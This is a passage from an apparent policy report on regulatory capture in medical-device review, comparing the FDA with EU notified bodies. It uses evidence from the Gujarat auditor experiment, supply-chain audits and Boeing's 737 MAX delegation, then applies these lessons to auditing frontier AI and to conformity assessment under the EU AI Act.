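Capture can also make regulation too strict or too lenient. Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established firms can bear the cost of the FDA's proof requirements for drugs far better than small innovators. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get a regulator to weaken its rules or their enforcement. Device makers' trade associations have mostly lobbied for faster and simpler review, so corrosive capture is the more likely danger for devices.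 Some large companies may still benefit from strict rules that their associations oppose.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which regulation is still better for the public than no regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced the regulation. They suspect that weak capture is common. Evidence that industry influences a regulator is therefore a reason to look for safeguards before abandoning the regulator.

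Opinions about who is captured are poor evidence of capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* found that interest groups that took part in FDA rulemaking were more likely to call a rulemaking captured when they had failed to get what they wanted.

### Four channels of influence

Companies can influence a reviewer through money, future jobs, the reviewer's need for their expertise, and politicians. Government licensing and private auditing are both open to all four, but in different ways.

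| Channel | FDA | Notified bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Industry fees cover about half of the device programme, but a company cannot choose another agency | Makers' fees are the main income, and a maker can choose another body |
| Career | Reviewers may hope to work for device makers | Assessors may hope to work for device makers |
| Expertise | Staff rely on companies' data and on outside specialists, some with industry ties | The same |
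| Politicians | Congress sets the budget and must renew the fee law | National governments designate and supervise the bodies on their territory |

Dependence on expertise is the hardest of these to detect, because a reviewer may adopt the industry's assumptions without noticing. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture and require the same standard of proof for it as for the other forms. When companies exert influence through politicians, the reviewer may not be at fault. If companies persuade legislators to write a weak standard, an assessor who applies it faithfully will approve weak products.

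### How makers choose notified bodies

Sorenson and Drummond (2014), in *Improving Medical Device Regulation*, report that standards of evidence differed between notified bodies under the directives and suggest that this may have encouraged manufacturers to seek out a less rigorous body. Their article compares laws and published literature, and does not track which manufacturers switched bodies or why.

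The refusal figures in the survey by Dobrzynska and colleagues come closest to measuring capture. One body had refused about one application in six, and another had refused none of 563. If the second had refused similar applications at the same rate, it would have turned down about 94. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but better applicants could, and so could a practice of letting makers withdraw weak applications before a formal refusal.

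A stronger test would be to follow makers after a refusal. If many of them obtained a certificate from another body with the same file, that would show they were shopping for leniency. Under the directives, confidentiality prevented outsiders from running this test, so capture would have been hard to detect even if it was common.

The MDR makes switching harder to hide. A maker may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and when it applies to a new one it must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. The MDR also forbids notified bodies from tying assessors' pay to the result of an assessment, and generally prevents a lead auditor from auditing the same maker for more than three years in a row. These rules address direct payment for approval and overfamiliarity, but the notified body still has a commercial reason to keep its clients.

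### Who supervises the notified bodies

When a government supervises its notified bodies loosely, the fees and jobs stay in the country, but any harm falls mostly on patients elsewhere because the certificates are valid throughout the EU. This gives national authorities a reason to be lenient, though it does not show that they were. Sorenson and Drummond found that the role of national authorities varied widely between member states.

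After the PIP breast implant scandal, the Commission and national authorities began joint inspections of notified bodies in 2013, and the MDR later made joint assessment part of designating them. The number of notified bodies fell by almost half between 2012 and early 2024. The fall is consistent with tougher supervision, but some bodies merged or chose not to apply under the new law, and British bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU's single market. The fall therefore does not show how many of the bodies that disappeared had been lax.

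Supervision was still uneven years after the MDR took effect. Osborne Clarke's *Proposed EU medtech laws seek more predictable and efficient notified body oversight* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation found "patchy oversight" and inconsistent expectations about evidence. Manufacturers can shop for a lenient assessor only if assessors differ, but they also complained about the inconsistency because they could not tell what an assessor would ask for.

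The revision the Commission proposed in December 2025 would replace the full reassessment of each notified body every five years with a check at least once a year. At least every second year, the team doing the check would have to include two experts appointed by the Commission. The Commission could also start a joint assessment itself if it thought a national investigation insufficient, which would make it harder for a government to shield a domestic assessor.

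The proposal's fee rules could reduce the risk of capture in one way and increase it in another. Notified bodies would have to publish their prices, cut them by at least half for the smallest companies and by at least a quarter for other small and medium-sized ones, and let all of these companies pay after the assessment. Published prices would make hidden favours harder. But a small company that fails its assessment may have no product to sell and no money to pay the bill, so deferred payment could give the assessor a new reason to want the company to pass.

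### Industry fees at the FDA

The FDA has become more dependent on industry money. According to figures in Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), fees supply $459 million of the $914 million device programme in fiscal year 2026, or 50%. In 2021 they supplied 35%. The programme includes work that is mostly taxpayer-funded, such as surveillance after sale. For device review alone, the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments of 2022* puts the share at 60% in 2025, up from 48% in 2021.

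A notified body also relies on its clients' fees, but the incentive is weaker at the FDA. The agency pools its fees, so a reviewer's salary does not depend on any particular applicant. In 2025 about a third of the fee revenue came from applications, and most of the rest came from annual registration fees that manufacturing sites pay whether or not the FDA approves anything. The current fee for a PMA application is less than a thousandth of the agency's annual spending on device review.

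Device companies exert leverage over the FDA collectively, through their trade associations. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the associations and FDA officials negotiate how much the companies will pay and what the agency will promise in return. In the current agreement, the industry accepted higher fees so that the FDA's device centre could hire more than 500 people, according to MedTech Dive. In July 2026 the two sides published a draft of the next agreement, which will run from October 2027 to September 2032. Congress must renew the law by the end of September 2027, and RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior official does not expect the 2026 elections to disrupt the renewal.

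The agreements tie funding to performance goals, which mostly concern speed and service. Because the FDA met its 2023 goal for written feedback to companies before they apply, it could raise an extra $17.3 million in 2025. If it had missed its hiring goal, it would have had to cut registration fees. No comparable payment depends on how few approved devices later injure patients, so managers have a financial reason to protect the timetable when it conflicts with safety.

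This is not the same as paying for approvals, since a refusal issued on time also meets a review deadline. It is also not clear that the fees have made reviews faster. Mark Leahey, head of the trade group Medical Device Manufacturers Association, told RAPS that talk of a "pay-to-play" scheme was "all nonsense" and that review times before and after the introduction of fees did not support it. Leahey has an obvious interest, and review times are weak evidence of whether reviewers became more lenient. But slow reviews are evidence against the view that companies get whatever they pay for. In August 2026, officials said that the next agreement would aim for more consistent reviews instead of shorter ones, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*.

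The FDA negotiates these agreements with the organisations that will pay its fees, which gives them a say over its priorities that no patient group has. *5 topics to watch as MDUFA negotiations restart* (Reuter, 2026) describes lobbyists asking for a renewal on similar terms while patient groups asked for more emphasis on safety.

### Congress and the FDA's budget

The conditions Congress added to stop fees from replacing public money also increase its power over the FDA. The agency may collect and spend device fees only if the public budget for its device programme stays above a minimum, which was $438.9 million in 2025. Congress provided $446.7 million that year. If it had provided about 2% less, the FDA would have lost the right to more than $400 million in fees. Legislators who want the agency to be gentler with a local manufacturer can therefore threaten this fee income with a small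 budget cut.

The White House's budget request for 2018 would have raised the industry's share of FDA device funding from about 27% to about 71%, according to Citeline's *71% Of US FDA Device Funding Would Come From User Fees*. Congress opposed the plan.

Companies can also help write the law. An article by the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank, reports that in December 2015 senior FDA officials and industry leaders worked together on the wording of most of the device provisions in a bill that became the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA and the industry called this standard practice. CEPR treats the collaboration as a sign that the agency had surrendered to industry, but it shows only that industry had access to the agency. Showing capture would require identifying provisions that industry obtained, that harmed patients, and that legislators would not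 otherwise have adopted.

### Staff who leave and advisers with ties

The best-known studies of FDA staff and advisers concern drugs. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Twenty-six had left the agency, and 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies.

That is a large share of the leavers, but the study did not examine the decisions they made as reviewers. A reviewer who hopes for a job might go easy on a future employer. Companies might equally prefer to hire the toughest reviewers, who know best what the FDA will reject, and the prospect of a job would then encourage reviewers to be rigorous. To find evidence of capture, a study would have to compare how reviewers who later joined industry and reviewers who stayed had judged similar applications.

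Research on advisory committees gives more direct evidence, because members' votes and declared interests are public. In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members of FDA drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who had served on that company's advisory board and had no ties to its competitors had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

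The last finding suggests that an exclusive relationship is more dangerous than industry experience as such. The cause is unclear, since a company may recruit advisers who already believe in its product. The FDA can also reject a committee's advice, so a biased vote may not lead to a biased decision.

The British regulator had the same difficulty with its expert group on metal-on-metal hips. Surgeons who know an implant well have often helped to design or test it, so a rule excluding all of them would leave the regulator with less informed advice.

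### When an agency becomes too cautious

Fear of blame can instead make a public agency too cautious. If it approves a dangerous implant, the victims can be identified and have lawyers, and legislators hold hearings. Patients who suffer or die while it delays a good implant usually never learn that the device existed. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in 1974 that Congress had repeatedly investigated the agency's approvals of drugs but had never investigated a failure to approve one.

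The approval model used earlier shows how this pressure interacts with capture. Let p be the probability that the product is good, H the weight the reviewer gives to harm, and g what the reviewer gains from any approval. The reviewer approves when

p − H(1 − p) + g ≥ 0, or p ≥ (H − g)/(1 + H)

| Reviewer | H | g | Probability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| Gains from every approval | 4 | 1 | 60% |
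| Fears blame | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| Gains from every approval and fears blame | 9 | 1 | 80% |

The reviewer under both pressures makes the same decisions as the unbiased one. We therefore cannot tell whether the FDA's decisions are too lenient or too strict just from knowing that it takes industry fees or fears congressional hearings.

The evidence on whether regulators are too cautious is mixed. Peltzman thought the American rules on proof for drugs were too strict, while Grennan and Town found those for stents about right or slightly lax. Both studies assess the system's evidence requirements more than the temperament of its officials. A regulator could also be too strict because established companies wanted to keep out newcomers. Its decisions alone could not show whether the cause was industry influence or fear of blame, so Carpenter and Moss ask for proof of what the industry did.

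Private assessors can also become too cautious if they fear their supervisors more than losing clients. Osborne Clarke warns that the findings of the proposed joint inspections could lead notified bodies to become stricter in some areas.

### No common measure of capture

No study appears to have measured capture in both the US and EU systems on the same scale. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found 139 empirical studies published between 2003 and 2024, of which 97 concerned the FDA, 16 concerned the EU and only five covered both. The reviewers sorted the studies into 13 themes, none of which was capture, conflicts of interest or the movement of staff, although the "miscellaneous" categories may include some work on these subjects. The review excluded studies of diagnostic devices and software, but it is unlikely to have missed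 a direct comparison.

Such a comparison would need to hold the legal standard constant. Researchers would also need to see the evidence that each assessor saw, but secrecy in Europe has prevented this.

Claims that one system is more captured than the other are therefore inferences from each system's incentives. An individual device manufacturer has more financial leverage over a notified body than over the FDA, while the industry as a whole can bargain with the FDA over its budget and goals. How much either pressure changes decisions is unknown.

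The FDA also discloses more about its dealings with industry than notified bodies do. It publishes minutes of its fee negotiations, and its advisers vote in public and declare their interests, whereas notified bodies negotiate with their clients in private. Critics will therefore find more documented signs of industry influence at the FDA, even if notified bodies are under greater influence.

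## Experiments and comparisons that change only who reviews or who pays

The EU and the US differ in their legal standards as well as their assessors, so a more direct test of private review would keep the standard fixed and change only the reviewer or the reviewer's incentives to be strict. No one has fully tested medical device review this way, but researchers ran such a test on pollution auditors in India.

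### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has used private environmental auditors since 1996, when its High Court created the scheme because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a factory with high pollution potential must hire and pay a certified auditor. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator can fine or close a factory that exceeds pollution limits, or cut off its electricity.

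The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the scheme's audit reports were unreliable, even though its rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

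Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in partnership with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants. For 240 factories nothing changed. For the other 233, chosen at random, the rules changed for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

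- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
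- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

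Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
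| Extra readings that auditors reported as compliant, compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain this, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two arrangements and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the reformed one.

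The factories in the reformed group responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste, a change of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the overall effect to 0.11 standard deviations and makes it only borderline significant, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

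The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

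### Which parts of the reform can be separated

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Only the bonus for accuracy began later, at the start of 2010. When it started, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, after falling through the previous year. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but its timing was not random, and something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors had already reported more pollution in the first year, so the other three changes had some effect without the bonus.

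Duflo and colleagues found evidence, which they call tentative, that back-checks alone made auditors' reports more accurate. At factories under the usual arrangement, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check.

The experiment always combined random assignment with central payment, so their separate effects are unknown. The researchers argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor has reason to keep a reputation for leniency even when a central fund pays. If nobody checks the readings, the auditor can pocket a higher fee or take a side payment from the factory. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on getting close to the 80% fall in false reports.

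The researchers estimated that the full package added costs of about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water, though they describe these figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the benefits might fade if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Factory audits for global brands

Data on factory inspections give a rough idea of how much it matters who pays when the auditing company stays the same. Many large brands require suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and send private auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared each factory with itself over time, which controls for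 lasting differences between factories.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. The average audit found 6.5 violations, so the difference is about 0.6. Auditors reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may have looked for the same problems as last time.

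Skill seemed to matter at least as much as payment. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. Teams that included women reported 5% to 7% more violations than all-male teams, perhaps partly because the mostly female workers spoke to them more freely. Teams reported slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

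These results are less secure than the Gujarat trial's because nobody assigned the payer at random or repeated the inspections. A lower count of violations could mean that the auditor overlooked some or that there were fewer to find. However, the brand usually decided who would pay, and interviewees told Short and colleagues that a factory's record did not drive the choice.

Payment had a far smaller effect than the whole Gujarat reform did. The two studies measured different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the gap is plausible, because the brands nearly always chose which factories to audit and were waiting for the results. A factory that pays has less influence over an auditor when a powerful customer also wants an honest report.

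### Private reviewers at the FDA

The FDA accredits private reviewers for some 510(k) submissions, which provides a partial test within medical devices. A 1997 law created the programme, and FDA's *510(k) Third-Party Review Program* describes participation as voluntary for the reviewers. The private reviewer examines the file, asks the maker to fix any gaps and sends a recommendation to the FDA. The agency can ask for more information before it makes the final decision, which the law requires within 30 days, excluding time spent waiting for answers.

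Private and public reviewers therefore apply the same standard to the same file, one after the other. FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers submissions from October 2022 to March 2026.

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (first half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
| Submissions with a final outcome | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| Private reviewer recommended clearance | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
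| FDA refused clearance | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Median days from private reviewer's receipt to FDA decision | 109 | 126 | 116 | 80 |

Few device makers use the programme. The 67 submissions in 2025 were less than 2% of all 510(k) submissions that year. Use has not grown. *In Compliance Magazine* reported 347 accepted submissions over an earlier 51-month period, or about 82 a year, compared with about 73 a year since October 2022. The FDA lists nine accredited reviewers, but two handled 96% of the recent submissions.

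Private review does not seem to save much time. The average submission in 2025 took 141 days, about the same as the 4.5 months that Gollaher and Goodall reported for ordinary 510(k) reviews after 2007. The 2026 times look better, but they leave out submissions still awaiting a decision, which are likely to include the slow ones.

The private reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 completed cases. Makers may have fixed or dropped weak files first, as they may do with notified bodies that refuse nobody, so the agency's decisions are more informative. The agency refused nine of the devices, or about 4%, and makers withdrew another 16 submissions, some perhaps because they expected a refusal. If the private reviewers had made the final decision, at least those nine devices would have gone on sale.

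The FDA's figures do not include how often its staff repeated a private reviewer's analysis. The agency asked for more information 64 times, about once for every four submissions, and usually spent around a month on each file. Nobody appears to have published recall rates for devices cleared this way, so it is unknown whether the nine refusals caught all the serious mistakes.

### Boeing's delegated engineers

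The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated more than the FDA has. It lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees carry out certification work on its behalf, and in 2005 it reorganised the system to give the manufacturers more authority. A Boeing engineer in this role applies the FAA's standard to Boeing's aircraft, and is less independent than an outside auditor, who at least has other clients.

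In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the airflow. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

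The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concludes that Boeing employees with delegated authority noticed important problems and raised them inside the company, but failed to keep the FAA adequately informed. According to the report, Boeing also withheld data from a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, while federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four.

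The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, attributes the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. But an agency can also fail because the people it relies on do not tell it what they know. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed that the system did not make delegated staff independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

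Delegation was only one of the causes. The watchdog found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. Without delegation, FAA engineers might have approved the same design under the same rules. They had missed serious problems before. After batteries on Boeing's 787 caught fire in 2013, accident investigators found that the FAA had failed to notice a gap in Boeing's safety assessment.

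There is also no comparison group of similar aircraft that the FAA certified alone. The watchdog credits the agency with a historically excellent safety record, much of which the agency built while delegating work to manufacturers. As with the histories of failed devices, we cannot estimate from this case how often delegation fails.

An earlier attempt to protect the delegated staff had not been enough. The FAA had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million, and the two most senior people in its delegated unit had to stop advocating for the company. The FAA approved the MAX 14 months later, though much of the plane's design work predated the settlement.

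After the crashes, Congress passed a 2020 law allowing larger penalties for manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegated staff, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. That is about half an hour of the company's 2018 gross profit, so the amount alone would hardly deter it. The watchdog lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft designs.

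### Whether the Gujarat reforms would work with few auditors and few clients

The Gujarat trial involved hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. The market for auditing frontier AI would have only a handful of clients and probably few qualified auditors. A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that an auditor has n clients who pay equal fees, and that a client will leave if it gets an honest but unfavourable report. Let q be the chance that a back-check exposes a false report, and c the chance that the regulator then withdraws the auditor's accreditation. Honesty costs the auditor 1/n of its income, while a false report risks all of it. Honesty therefore pays only if

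q × c > 1/n

| Number of clients | Chance of exposure needed if the regulator always withdraws accreditation | Chance needed if it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 1% | More than 2% |
| 10 | More than 10% | More than 20% |
| 4 | More than 25% | More than 50% |
| 1 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Boeing's delegated engineers were in the position of an auditor with one client. Many people are honest even when it hurts them, and these engineers did raise concerns inside the company. But the threat of losing their FAA role could not outweigh the threat of losing their job. Fines, legal liability and protection from dismissal would all strengthen the incentive to be honest.

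Having few auditors makes the problem worse, because the regulator may be unwilling to withdraw accreditation from a firm it cannot replace. If the FDA dropped one of its two busy private reviewers, most of the work would go to the other.

Having the regulator assign auditors would help more in a small market than in a large one. The client could no longer dismiss the auditor, so the auditor would not lose the income from that client by reporting honestly. This works even with two auditors, although each would often see the same clients and might grow too familiar with them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The auditing firm could then change the individuals on the team more often, since returning auditors are associated with fewer reported violations in the factory data.

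Central payment is also possible with few clients, but each would supply a large share of the fund. If five companies paid equally, any one could withhold a fifth of the budget. A compulsory levy set in law would be safer than one the companies renegotiate.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, the researchers could rank dozens of auditors, and a second measurement of the same chimney showed fairly clearly whether a reading was accurate. With three auditors and five clients, a regulator could not easily tell a lenient auditor from one that happened to get the safest products. Many audits also depend on judgement, so there is no correct reading to compare them with. One alternative is to plant a known fault and see whether the auditor reports it, an idea the Gujarat researchers trace to a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012).

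Large audit firms might be more honest even without these reforms because they have a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American history shows the need for oversight even there. They cite a study of one such market, credit rating, by Strobl and Xia (2011), which looked at companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

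A regulator can check private auditors' work more easily when there are few products. The FDA spends about a month on each file that its private reviewers send, which would be expensive for thousands of devices but manageable for a dozen products a year. The regulator would still need staff who understand what they are checking. The FAA office dedicated to overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and still did not fully understand MCAS before the first crash.

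## High-risk AI systems under product rules in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk AI system and sells it under its own name, called the provider, usually checks its own work before sale. Private auditors, called notified bodies, must take part only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products.

An AI component in a product is high-risk under the law partly because the product already needs an outside assessment. The website of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, misleadingly states almost the reverse, that notified bodies must be involved if an AI system is high-risk. The guide to national authorities on artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) correctly limits outside assessment to certain biometric systems and regulated products.

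### Two lists of high-risk uses

The first list contains EU product laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside assessment of a product and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. The machinery law was on this list until 2026, when legislators decided that it should contain its own AI requirements.

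The second list covers stand-alone systems in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide on loans. A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself and must document it. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

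Systems on both lists must meet the same requirements. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, write technical documentation, and make sure the system keeps logs. The provider must also give users clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between the error rates for men and women. Until technical standards exist, providers must largely work out for themselves what "appropriate" means. In the US, by contrast, device makers seeking premarket approval often have to meet a numerical goal agreed in advance.

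### Who assesses which system

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures for each kind of system. The table combines its findings with the 2026 amendments.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
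| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public authority acting as the notified body |
| AI in products that must have an outside assessment, such as most diagnostic software | A notified body |
| AI in products whose law waives outside assessment if the maker follows standards, such as some watercraft | The maker, if it also follows standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements |

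Most stand-alone high-risk systems in Europe will therefore have no pre-deployment assurance. The main public control on them comes after sale, when authorities can demand documents, investigate and impose fines.

The 2026 amendments also created a mixed arrangement for a small group of systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly.

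Because the Commission appoints the assessor, the provider has less opportunity to look for a lenient one. But the provision lacks the central payment and back-checks that Gujarat combined with appointed auditors. It will also cover few systems, because most high-risk products stay under national supervision and biometrics is the only stand-alone category that can require a notified body.

### A hiring system

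For example, a company that sells software to rank job applicants by their CVs cannot use the exemption, because employment is on the list of high-risk areas and ranking people involves profiling them. The company tests whether the software marks down qualified women or older applicants, records the software's data sources and known weaknesses, and designs it so that a recruiter can understand and override a ranking.

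The company then follows a procedure called internal control. It verifies that its quality management system, the procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's rules. It examines its technical documentation against the requirements and checks that the software and the plan for monitoring it after sale match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database, without having to show the test results to an outsider first.

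An error in this process may be hard to detect later, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the others, whereas a patient with a faulty implant often has symptoms. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control checks the quality management system only once, while a notified body would keep it under surveillance. Their point is sound, because a hiring system's behaviour can change when the provider updates it or when different people start applying. They do, however, work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets assessors, so their employer has an interest in outside assessment.

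### An AI diagnostic device

Software that examines chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer is at least class IIa under the MDR because it informs diagnosis, and it belongs in a higher class if a wrong result could cause serious harm. A notified body must therefore assess it, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

The maker goes through one procedure for both laws. For the MDR, the notified body examines the clinical evidence that the software finds cancers as claimed. For the AI Act, it also examines, for example, whether the training images represent the intended patients. It can ask for the training and test data, require more tests or run its own. If it still cannot verify that the device complies, it can ask for access to the model. If the training data do not meet the AI Act's requirements, the maker has to retrain the software before applying again.

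The 2026 amendments closed one gap in this procedure. Some older product laws let an assessor approve a product without examining how the maker manages quality. The Commission proposed adding that examination, but Jacobs and colleagues warned that its draft would drop the technical checks on the AI in some cases. The final text requires both the quality management examination and the technical checks.

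Another gap is that the MDR exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even some in higher risk classes. AI in those devices is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's requirements for such systems do not apply to it.

### The new dates and the missing standards

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July, moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators' main reasons were the lack of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

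A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed both dates. Only one harmonised standard had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.

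That standard, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It covers quality management, so it can help the hiring company organise its work, but it does not specify how accurate or fair the software must be. A biometric provider cannot fully apply standards that do not yet exist, so it will need a notified body to perform the assessment unless the Commission issues common specifications.

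### Too few designated assessors

A notified body for medical devices will eventually also need a designation under the AI Act to assess AI. Probably none had one at the end of 2026. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expected that designation procedures might not start until early 2027, because the EU and national governments first had to adopt further rules. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that grant designations. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes the testing company DEKRA as the first accredited assessor for biometrics, but accreditation only supports an application for designation.

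The amendments temporarily allow notified bodies already designated under a product law to assess the AI requirements too, if their existing designation covered certain conditions on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

The temporary power may expire too soon. The Regulation's preamble describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules apply to products. The binding article sets only the deadline for applications. If the preamble's time limit applies, a body still waiting for its designation in early 2028 would have to stop assessing AI devices just as demand rose.

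Time is short even without that problem. A technical file takes nearly 22 months on average under the MDR, so a maker that wanted a certificate covering both laws by August 2028 should have applied around October 2026, when only one standard was available. The time limits that start in February 2027 should help later applicants.

### What compliance may cost

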